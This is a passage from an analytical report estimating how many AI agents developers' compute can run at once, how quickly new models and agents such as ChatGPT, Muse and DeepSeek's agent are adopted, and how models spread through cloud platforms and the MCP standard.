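### Counting digital workers

One way around the problem is to count work instead of instances. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI's chips could do, counting only tasks the models could already perform, and expressed the result as a number of "digital workers".

The calculation starts with the tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for serving. Chips reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed when they serve a model, so Epoch AI put the useful output at about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a day. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter that the model activates, and Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model,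 activates 50 to 300 billion. That gives

10²⁵ FLOP a day / 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token ≈ 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day

The other estimate starts from use. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for software that calls the models directly:

4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 19 trillion. It also compared this with the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models processed in mid-2025, but that is a weak check. In its later work on the compute crunch, Epoch AI said Google's totals very likely include the text its models read as well as the text they write. If the models read eight tokens for each one they wrote, they would have written only about 4 trillion a day.

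People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token does as much as a token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of about 80 million people. The estimate is lower if it is based on how many tokens GPT-5 uses on real tasks. In tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

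Combining these conversions, Epoch AI arrived at a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The inputs contribute very unequally to that spread:

| Input | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute, in H100-equivalents | 0.8–1.4 million | 1.8 |
| Share of rated speed achieved | 5–30% | 6 |
| Computing per token | 100–600 billion FLOP | 6 |
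| Tokens per human working day | 240,000–8 million | 33 |

The conversion to working days has by far the widest range. Uncertainty about chip speed and model size matters less than the table suggests, because the estimate from messages depends on neither. Better data on OpenAI's hardware would therefore narrow the interval only a little. The right conversion also varies by task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would spend thinking about it, but it may need millions to fix a difficult bug.

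An older method divides the available compute by an estimate of the brain's processing, often 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, enough for 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 60 times as large as 116,000. Working hours account for a factor of three in this gap, because the older method assumes brains that run all day, while a digital worker's day lasts eight hours.

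The remaining factor of 20 comes from assuming that a model needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, GPT-5 would produce between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens a second, whereas a person thinks at about 8 tokens a second. The token method is more convincing for tasks that models can already do, because it is based on the computing they need. The brain method might be more accurate for work that models can't yet do.

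### The same sum with newer figures

OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 was about 1,743,000 H100-equivalents, of which roughly half, or 871,500, served its products. If everything else in Epoch AI's calculation stays fixed, the number of digital workers rises in proportion:

7 million × (871,500 / 480,000) = 12.7 million

This is a simple rescaling and not an estimate by Epoch AI. The 90% interval would run from about 700,000 to 540 million.

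A calculation based on prices gives a somewhat lower figure. Milkweed's *Compute as People* starts from METR's finding that about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human work. It estimates that a model needs about half an hour on an H100 to do an hour of expert work. At that rate, OpenAI's 871,500 H100-equivalents could do the work of 1.7 million people at any moment, or 5.2 million eight-hour workdays every 24 hours. The prices include the seller's profit, so this method probably overstates the computing needed and understates the number of workers.

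The AgentPerf results allow a rough count of simultaneous agents instead of workers. NVIDIA reports 2,600 agents per megawatt for the older H200 chip and 61,400 for the newer GB300. OpenAI could therefore run about 2.5 million agents on H200s, or 58 million on GB300s, if half of its 1.9 gigawatts served agents. Both figures are somewhat too high because the test counts only the power that the AI chips draw, not the power used by the equipment around them. The test also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which may need more or less computing power than OpenAI's models.

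Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Longer tasks, however, reduce the number of copies that can run at once. In Epoch AI's analysis of the compute crunch, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could together generate 20 billion tokens a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million when each contains 128,000. A shift from short questions to long programming sessions could cancel several years of hardware growth. The figure of 12.7 million is probably too low for the end of 2026, but nobody outside OpenAI has the data on its newest models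 to say by how much.

### Turning training hardware over to serving

Earlier work estimated how many copies of a model could run on the hardware that trained it. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy, so a developer that finishes a training run has enough chips to run a great many copies.

Holden Karnofsky made an influential version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. The post describes a hypothetical AI system, built around 2036, that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. Karnofsky assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal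 to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of those copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the developer spread the 10³⁰ FLOP over a year, the same chips could run about 320 million copies at a time. If training took only 100 days, the developer must have had more chips, which could run nearly 1.2 billion. The number depends just as much on the computing power each copy is assumed to need. Karnofsky's figure for this was a tenth of the central estimate in the report on which the post drew. With that central estimate and the same amount of training compute, all these numbers would be ten times smaller.

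Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy applied the same reasoning to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies hardware that performs 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, that hardware could generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson calculated that this was enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each, a generous estimate of how fast a person thinks, speaks and writes.

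Extending this to future models requires a guess about the cost of a token. Suppose a later model takes 10,000 times as much computing to train, over the same number of days:

| Assumed change in computing per token | Copies on the training hardware |
|---|---|
| Rises 10,000-fold, in step with training | 300,000 |
| Rises 100-fold | 30 million |
| Stays the same | 3 billion |

The middle row follows Davidson's extrapolation, in which the developer makes the model 100 times larger and trains it on 100 times as much text. Prices support the bottom row, since GPT-4o launched at a quarter to a sixth of GPT-4's launch price per token. But newer models write many more tokens for each piece of work. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 28 and 280 tokens for every second a person would have needed, up to 28 times Davidson's allowance. Cheaper tokens therefore don't produce a matching increase in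 the number of workers.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly forecasts that in about 2027 a developer could use its training resources to run millions of instances, each working on its own task at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million instances at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people, so forecasts of instances aren't directly comparable with forecasts of digital workers.

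All these estimates assume that the developer stops training, or at least does not start the next run on the same chips, but it usually needs those chips for the next model. If OpenAI had switched all its chips to running copies at the end of 2025, the rescaled estimate would have doubled to about 25 million digital workers.

A year earlier, the same switch would have made a larger difference. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on serving. Switching all of that compute to serving would have multiplied its serving capacity by 3.2. As a company uses more of its chips to serve customers, it has fewer left to switch when it suddenly needs to run more copies.

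The hardware used for a single training run can also be a poor guide to how many copies can run at once. Most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. Copies can also run on rented chips or, if the model is open-weight, on other people's chips, so their number can exceed what the training hardware could run.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

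In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that it can when a smooth force acts on the fluid, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company organised the work.

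OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at the same time in the group that found a proof for Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that others had solved two of the problems, and it launched groups of agents on all those still open. The agents could run code, search a stored version of the internet and send messages within their own group. Nearly 100 of them settled a question related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the earlier solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

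The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 of them worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote on average

130 billion / (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens a second

This average is close to the speed at which commercial models reply to a single user, so the agents must have been writing almost constantly. It is approximate because OpenAI moved agents during the run and its token count may include groups that failed.

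The run used about 35 billion tokens a day, or 0.2% of the 19 trillion a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 serving capacity could have supported about 5 million such agents if their tokens had needed no more computing than GPT-5's. They probably needed more, since GPT-5 was priced at $10 per million output tokens, while the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one OpenAI used, was about $50. If computing per token rose in proportion to price, the same capacity would have supported about 1 million agents.

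A large company could easily afford to repeat the run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens written across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounts for $6.5 million of that, or about $7 per agent per hour.

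OpenAI also replaced the model partway through, when a further trained version became available. An operator can therefore change the model behind thousands of agents while they are working, which would help if the first version had a fault but could spread a mistake in the new version just as fast.

### How many agents people actually run

Few users run more than three agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* examined 30 days of data from Claude Code users to find the most sessions each user had open at the same time. The peak was one or two sessions for 84% of users, three for 11.4%, and four or more for 4.7%.

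The user's attention often limits how many copies they can run at once. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, explains that a programmer has to review the code agents write, and even one agent can write it faster than a person can review it. Willison had nevertheless begun to run several at once.

Heavy users run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on the use of OpenAI's agent product Codex, found that more than 10% of users had three or more agents running simultaneously at some point each week. The numbers were higher inside OpenAI, where employees can use as much AI as they like. According to Vaughan's (2026) summary of the paper, 28.6% of staff regularly oversaw five or more agents at once, and only 10.7% kept to one. In June 2026, the median employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, they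 ran for 71 hours a day, about the same as three agents working around the clock.

OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, but their use suggests how much demand there would be if price and usage limits did not constrain it. The June figures are probably out of date. Running time at the 99th percentile had risen by 88% since April, and Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Some of that spending may have gone to longer tasks or more expensive models rather than more agents.

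Modest use by each employee can add up to many instances running at one company. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Assuming that models read 25 tokens for each one they write, Epoch AI calculates that they wrote about 1 million tokens per employee per day. If each agent wrote 41 tokens a second, as the Navier–Stokes agents did, producing that much text would take more than 20,000 agents writing day and night, twice as many as were in the group that found the proof.

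Surveys that ask companies how many agents they have produce much smaller numbers. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) gives an average of 12 per organisation. CIO Dive (2026) reports that the 1,050 IT leaders surveyed expected the number to reach 20 by 2027. Jitterbit (2026), another software vendor, puts the average at 28 among businesses that have deployed any. These surveys count the agents a company has set up, such as one for customer service and another for invoices. A single customer-service agent may run as thousands of instances during a busy hour and as none at night.

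## How fast do people and businesses take up a new model or agent?

Meta's agent Muse had one of the fastest launches of 2026, with 10 million people signing up in about six weeks. A developer can reach far more people in a few days by adding a new model to a product that people already use. In many workplaces and online shops, uptake is much slower.

### What an adoption curve counts

An adoption curve plots the number of users against time, but companies count users in several ways. Downloads and accounts are usually running totals, which keep rising even if most people use the product only once. Daily users are the different people who use the product on a given day, and weekly users are those who use it at least once in seven days, so both counts can fall if people stop using it.

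Counts of Muse users differ by a factor of four, depending on whether they include everyone who set up an account or only daily users. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, counted 10.9 million downloads in the first 40 days (Ammon News, *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days*, 2026). It found that daily users first reached 2.5 million on 16 October. Five days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the same people as users. Zuckerberg also said that about 25% of the people who set up Muse use it daily (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026), which is about 2.5 million people and agrees with Sensor Tower's count.

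For most harms, the number of daily or weekly users is a better measure of exposure than downloads, because people who have stopped using an app are rarely exposed. It is hard to convert daily users into weekly users, because the daily average can be anything from a seventh of the weekly number, if everyone comes once a week, to all of it, if everyone comes every day.

Usage data also leave some people out. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month, and excludes anyone under 18. It shows each region's growth relative to July 2023 but gives no totals. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) excludes the company's business and education products and its programming agent, Codex. These data therefore miss much of the spread of OpenAI's agents.

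How a product's user count grows matters as much as how large it is. A product that gains the same number of users every day grows linearly, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If it gains the same percentage every day, it grows exponentially and its doubling time stays constant. Two user counts fit either pattern perfectly, so it takes at least three to distinguish them.

### ChatGPT since 2022

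OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users a year later. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) gives the figure for October 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the number at 1.2 billion in late September 2026. The doubling times are

November 2023 to October 2025: T = 23 / log₂(800 / 100) = 23 / 3 = 7.7 months

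October 2025 to September 2026: T = 12 / log₂(1,200 / 800) = 12 / 0.585 = 20.5 months

The doubling time nearly tripled, but the average monthly gain hardly changed. ChatGPT added about 30 million weekly users a month in the first period and 33 million in the second. Continuing at the first doubling time for another year would have brought it to 2.4 billion users in October 2026, twice the real number. Three counts can't show how growth varied between them, but they rule out a constant doubling time.

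Sensor Tower's figures also point to slower growth. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the app reached 1 billion users in June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, and that its users grew 62% in a year. At that rate, the number of users doubles every 17 months. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million to 1 billion monthly users in the year to October 2026, a similar rate at which users double about every 19 months.

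Smaller products grew faster. In a year, monthly users of the Claude app rose by 640% and those of Meta AI by 973%. An increase of 640% means 7.4 times as many users, so Claude's user count doubled every 4.2 months on average, and Meta AI's every 3.5 months.

Use can grow much faster than the number of users. ThakiCloud's *Global Expansion and Economic Impact of ChatGPT Usage Patterns*, a summary of research by OpenAI, reports that people sent ChatGPT 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.63 billion a year later, a doubling time of 4.7 months. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, so personal messages grew eightfold, doubling every 4 months, while work messages grew 3.3-fold, doubling every 7. One reason for the growth may be that people use ChatGPT more over time. In OpenAI's later data, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.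 But that sample includes only people who sent a message in their first 28 days.

News can also change the adoption curve overnight. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT rose about 295% from the previous day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app on the iPhone. A doubling time measured that week would have reflected a reaction to the news.

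### The agents of 2026

OpenAI's agent products Codex and ChatGPT Work reached 10 million weekly users in July 2026. A single count is not enough to calculate a growth rate, but several counts exist for two other agents.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, released its agent software on 13 August 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) gives three counts of daily users: 271,000 for the week to 30 September, 429,000 for the week to 7 October and 1.54 million for the week to 4 November. Over the whole 35 days,

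T = 35 / log₂(1,540,000 / 271,000) = 35 / 2.51 = 14 days

The last count may not be comparable with the others, because 钛媒体's *DeepSeek Harness首次披露* gives it as the figure for 4 November alone and the September figure as a seven-day average. 4 November was a Wednesday, when people probably use a work tool more than at the weekend. If use that day was 20% above the weekly average, the comparable figure would be 1.28 million and the doubling time 15.6 days. A weekly average also best represents the middle of its week, which adds three days to the interval. A fair estimate of the doubling time is therefore about 16 days, with a range of 14 to 17.

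DeepSeek's three counts show that percentage growth in daily users slowed. The number was doubling every 10.6 days in the first week and every 15 days over the next four weeks. If the first week's percentage growth had continued, the agent would have had 2.7 million daily users on 4 November. If it had kept adding the same number of people each day as in the first week, it would have had 1.06 million. The actual figure was between the two.

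The starting date also makes adoption look faster. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026) reports that the September count came right after DeepSeek released a desktop version. In the seven weeks before that, the agent had gained at most a few hundred thousand daily users. But the count covers only people who connect to DeepSeek's own servers. The software is open-source, so others can run it elsewhere without being counted.

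These agent users are also far more active than chatbot users. DeepSeek estimates that they use around 92 trillion tokens a day, or 60 million each. Much of that is probably text that the agents reread at every step. Even so, serving a million agent users can take more computing power than serving a hundred million chatbot users.

Muse had 5 million downloads after 22 days and 10.9 million after 40. If both counts used the same method, the formula gives

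T = 18 / log₂(10.9 / 5) = 18 / 1.12 = 16 days

This growth is less like DeepSeek's than it looks, because Muse's downloads are a running total that started at zero. Any such total doubles between day 20 and day 40 if daily downloads stay constant. Muse gained about 227,000 downloads a day in the first 22 days and 328,000 a day in the next 18, an increase of 44%. If the total had grown exponentially, doubling every 16 days, daily downloads would have more than doubled between the midpoints of those two periods.

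Some people download an app without setting it up, so the 5 million downloads and the 10 million accounts on 21 October aren't directly comparable. Treating them as the same measure makes growth look even steadier, at roughly 230,000 a day throughout. The average also depends on the launch date, which Veiga places in August but Sensor Tower's 40-day count implies was about 8 September. A mid-August launch would cut the average to about 150,000 new accounts a day.

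The choice between a steady intake and exponential growth makes little difference over a few days and an enormous one over a few months. Starting from the 10.9 million downloads on day 40:

| Assumption about Muse | 3 days later | 85 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Same average intake as in the first 40 days | 11.7 million | 34 million |
| Doubling every 16 days | 12.4 million | 433 million |

The last figure exceeds the combined population of the US and Canada, the only countries where Muse was available. Extrapolating DeepSeek's 16-day doubling time has the same problem, since its agent would pass 1.2 billion daily users by early April 2027. A two-week doubling time helps estimate growth over the next week or two. To estimate growth over several months, a planner needs to know where the new users come from and how many stay.

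Many of Muse's users came through advertising. Meta spent 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in October, up from 23% in September, and could promote it to people who already used Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Of those who installed the app in the US, 30% were still using it after 7 days and 23% after 14, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for rival apps. In mid-October, the number of daily users was growing by 15% a week, a rate that would double it in 35 days. Muse was adding about 47,000 daily users each day, or one for every seven downloads. If downloads stay level while people continue to drop out, the number of daily users will eventually stop growing.

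| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's agent, daily users, 30 September to 4 November 2026 | 5.7-fold in 35 days | 14–17 days |
| Muse, daily users, mid-October 2026 | 15% in a week | 35 days |
| Meta AI, monthly app users, year to June 2026 | 10.7-fold | 3.5 months |
| Claude, monthly app users, year to June 2026 | 7.4-fold | 4.2 months |
| ChatGPT, daily messages, year to June 2025 | 5.8-fold | 4.7 months |
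| ChatGPT, weekly users, November 2023 to October 2025 | 8-fold in 23 months | 7.7 months |
| ChatGPT, monthly app users, year to June 2026 | 1.6-fold | 17 months |
| ChatGPT, weekly users, October 2025 to September 2026 | 1.5-fold in 12 months | 20.5 months |

### A new model behind an existing product

A new model spreads fastest when people don't have to do anything to get it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users according to LLMBase's *OpenAI ChatGPT Usage Study Shows Consumer Adoption Patterns and Economic Value Creation* (2025). GPT-5 automatically determined when to use extended reasoning. Before then, people usually had to select a separate reasoning model, and few did.

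Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, it had risen from 7% to 24%, which is 1.8 doublings in three days. By comparison, ChatGPT took almost two years to double its weekly users three times.

These figures understate the switch because they leave out everyone who got a quick GPT-5 reply without extended reasoning. They are still a measured example of how a default can change behaviour. The reasoning models had been available for months, but the share of people using one jumped within days of OpenAI no longer requiring people to choose it.

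Uptake is slower when people have to take a step themselves, even if the company already has a large audience. Meta's apps had an average of 3.64 billion daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and the company promoted Muse heavily to those in the US and Canada. Muse still took about six weeks to reach 10 million accounts, because each person had to install the app and set it up. Software that calls a model through an API also tends to switch to new models slowly, because its developer often names a particular version, and the software keeps using that version until someone changes the setting or the provider retires the model.

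When a new model becomes the default in an existing product, the product's existing user base determines how widely the model is used, and the doubling times in the table are irrelevant for the first few weeks.

### Slow uptake by businesses and shoppers

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

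These surveys count different things. The Census figure counts a shop with three employees and a bank with 100,000 as one business each, so it is a poor guide to the share of workers who use AI. In Gallup's survey, a person who asked a chatbot three questions all year may count among the 53%. Publication dates can also mislead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) states that over a quarter of US workers report using ChatGPT for work. The page is dated January 2026, but it describes ChatGPT as two and a half years old, so the figure is probably from mid-2025.

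Consumers have so far made almost no use of agents for some of the tasks that AI companies like to demonstrate. Uber completed 320 million rides and deliveries during the week of Halloween 2026. Other companies' agents booked four of the rides and about 500 of the deliveries (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*), or about 1.6 orders per million. The chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash said agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders in total." Airbnb, which takes nearly half a million bookings a day, called the number made through agents immaterial. An executive at Booking Holdings, which owns several travel sites, said referrals from language models accounted for less than 1% of room nights, according to the travel publication Skift.

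爱范儿's *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026) points out that the Uber figure covers only completed orders, so nobody knows how many people asked an agent for a ride and gave up. The ChatGPT and Claude connections to Uber send the customer to Uber's app to finish booking, and Uber hasn't explained how it counts those trips.

The share would be tiny even if the count were far off. A simple explanation is that an agent can save customers little time. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that a typical customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, argued that people enjoy looking for a place to stay and want to choose it with their companions. Muse and OpenAI's rival agent, Dots, had also been available for only about two months. Muse's users do give it other work, such as handling email and calendars, so it could have 10 million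 accounts even with only four Uber rides.

Uber's own staff took up agents quickly over the same year. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that weekly agent requests at the company grew 9.4-fold between February and late August, doubling about every two months. Uber's engineers ran more than 30,000 agent tasks a day, and agents accounted for over 70% of proposed code changes. A fault in how agents write code would therefore have spread quickly through Uber in 2026, although almost nobody would have noticed any effect from a fault in how they book rides. Because uptake depends so heavily on the task, an average for "AI adoption" is of little use in judging a particular risk.

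### Launches without a famous curve

Most of the fast curves come from products that succeeded, and nobody publishes charts of the thousands of apps that people ignored. Muse was only the twelfth app to reach 10 million US downloads in 40 days. Most of the other eleven are mobile games, though the exceptions include Meta's Threads and the streaming service Disney+. Because of this selection bias, averaging the doubling times of well-known launches shows how fast successful products grow, but not how fast the next product is likely to grow.

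Companies also choose when to publish. DeepSeek released its first user figures after they had passed 1.5 million, and began the series just after the desktop version came out. It might have published nothing if growth had stalled at 300,000. Meta announced its account total soon after it passed 10 million.

A product that starts slowly can still grow quickly later. IT之家's *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026) compares Sensor Tower's US downloads over each app's first 40 days. Muse had more than 10 million, ChatGPT 3.7 million, Grok 500,000 and Claude 200,000, but Claude's app later grew more than sevenfold in a year. Counting only US downloads favours Muse, since ChatGPT had about 15 million worldwide in that period, more than Muse. ChatGPT's app also came out half a year after its website, when many people already had an account.

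How much selection bias matters depends on the purpose. The famous adoption curves greatly overstate how fast a typical new agent will spread. A regulator preparing for the worst plausible case still has good reason to study them, as long as it treats them as rare. The bias hardly matters for a new default model in ChatGPT or Gemini, because the size of the audience is known before the release.

### Delayed and staged releases

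How quickly a model is adopted also depends on where and to whom its developer offers it. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared EU and UK release dates with those in the US and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap. They found that 11% of releases came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% in the UK.

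The researchers tentatively judged that regulation was the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially its rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any of the cases. Nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity or missing language support. The percentages imply about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice. The causes are less certain than the count because companies don't always give their reasons publicly.

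Delays were spread unevenly. About 26% of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU. Only one model was late there while it ranked as the world's most capable. This was Claude 3 Opus, whose web version Anthropic released in the EU 71 days after the US. European developers could build products on it through the API from the first day, so the delay affected only chatbot users. In the first five months of 2026, no public release was late in either place.

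A delay of this kind shifts the adoption curve later. For a product whose users double every 16 days, 71 days is 4.4 doublings, so on any given date early in its growth, a late region would have about a twentieth of the users it would have had without the delay. If people in the US discover a fault and the developer corrects it within the 71 days, users in the late region never encounter it, but they also go without the model's benefits for that time.

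Some developers now restrict who can use a new model. According to the newsletter AI Central, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but gave access only to a limited group of organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The GovAI study lists two OpenAI models, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, that also went only to selected users. Adoption of such a model stays flat while access is closed and jumps each time the developer admits a new group. Uptake during the closed period reflects the developer's caution, so it can't be used to predict demand after a wider release.

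A staged release reduces harm mainly after the developer has noticed a problem. Suppose a fault harms one person per 100,000 user-days, and the developer notices it after 20 people have reported harm. If everyone harmed reports it immediately, detection takes 2 million user-days, which is two days of use by 1 million people or about half an hour of use by 100 million. Either way, the fault harms 20 people before the developer notices it. If the developer then needs three days to find the cause and fix it, the fault harms another 30 people in the smaller group or 3,000 in the larger one.

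The calculation assumes that the first users resemble later ones. Early access to Mythos went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which have large security teams. These companies may find technical faults quickly but never encounter problems that affect teenagers or small businesses. Meta launched Muse in two countries first, which gave it ordinary users from the beginning but could not reveal faults in languages that few people there speak.

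Competitors limit how long a staged release can work. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, estimates that open-source models match a new frontier capability after about six months. Defenders can use that time to fix the flaws that Mythos finds, but CEPS warns that the delay only helps if access extends beyond the largest companies. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, the original developer no longer controls how many people can use that capability.

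## How fast do models get connected to other software and copied by others?

A model's reach can grow even if its developer signs up no new users. Other companies can build the model into their products through its API, and people can give an agent access to more of their accounts. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it, change it and pass it on. All of this can happen within days, but some of it is much easier to undo than the rest.

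### Cloud platforms and coding tools

Large cloud companies resell access to other developers' models, Amazon through Bedrock and Microsoft through Foundry. A business that already rents computers from Amazon can usually use a new model through its existing account, and its customers may not know which model they are using.

In 2026 new models often reached these platforms on launch day or a day later. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Amazon and Microsoft added it at the same time, according to Asianet Newsable. On 9 June GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot, a programming assistant used inside code editors. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and GitHub (2026) offered it in Copilot the next day. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) describes an initial release to a limited set of organisations, followed by a wider rollout to OpenAI's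 API, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Bedrock.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models took longer to reach GitHub (2026), which began offering them on 9 July, more than a week after their launch. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI first opened them only to a small group of partners that the US government had approved, which probably explains the delay.

These gaps understate how long it takes to connect a model. GitHub's announcements of Fable 5 and Astra both include results from its own tests, so it almost certainly had access before the public did. Customers may also start using a model some time after it becomes available. GitHub rolled Fable 5 out gradually and left it off by default for business customers, whose administrators had to enable it.

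A company can also cut such a connection quickly, as GitHub did with Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after adding the model, GitHub suspended it throughout Copilot following an announcement by Anthropic. The suspension took effect the same day, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Anthropic put Fable 5 back online on 1 July, the day after the US Commerce Department lifted its export controls, so the 19-day gap was due more to a legal restriction than to any technical difficulty. Info-Tech Research Group reports that Amazon was still working to restore the model on Bedrock that week.

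The developer can end an API connection by refusing requests that reach its own servers, a platform can stop offering the model, and a customer can switch to another one. The developer has less direct control when a cloud company handles the requests. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), advertises that its Bedrock service keeps customers' data within AWS.

A developer may also find it harder to trace a fault when people use its model through another company's product. Anthropic kept prompts and replies from Fable 5 in Copilot for up to 30 days so that its safety software could look for abuse. It kept none from its other models in Copilot, so it could not have searched old conversations with those models to find out when a problem began.

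### A common standard for tools

A model that can only write text needs other software to send an email or look up an order. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for making that connection. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services could take 1,000 separate pieces of software without a standard, but only 110 if each application and each service adds support for MCP once.

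The software on the service's side is an MCP server. It offers one or more tools, such as "send a Gmail message", each with a name and a description of the inputs it needs. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how an agent uses a server. The application gets the list of tools from the server and passes it to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result for the model to read.

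A year after MCP's launch, Anthropic said that ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and several other products had adopted it. A new model behind ChatGPT can therefore use servers that people connected before the model existed.

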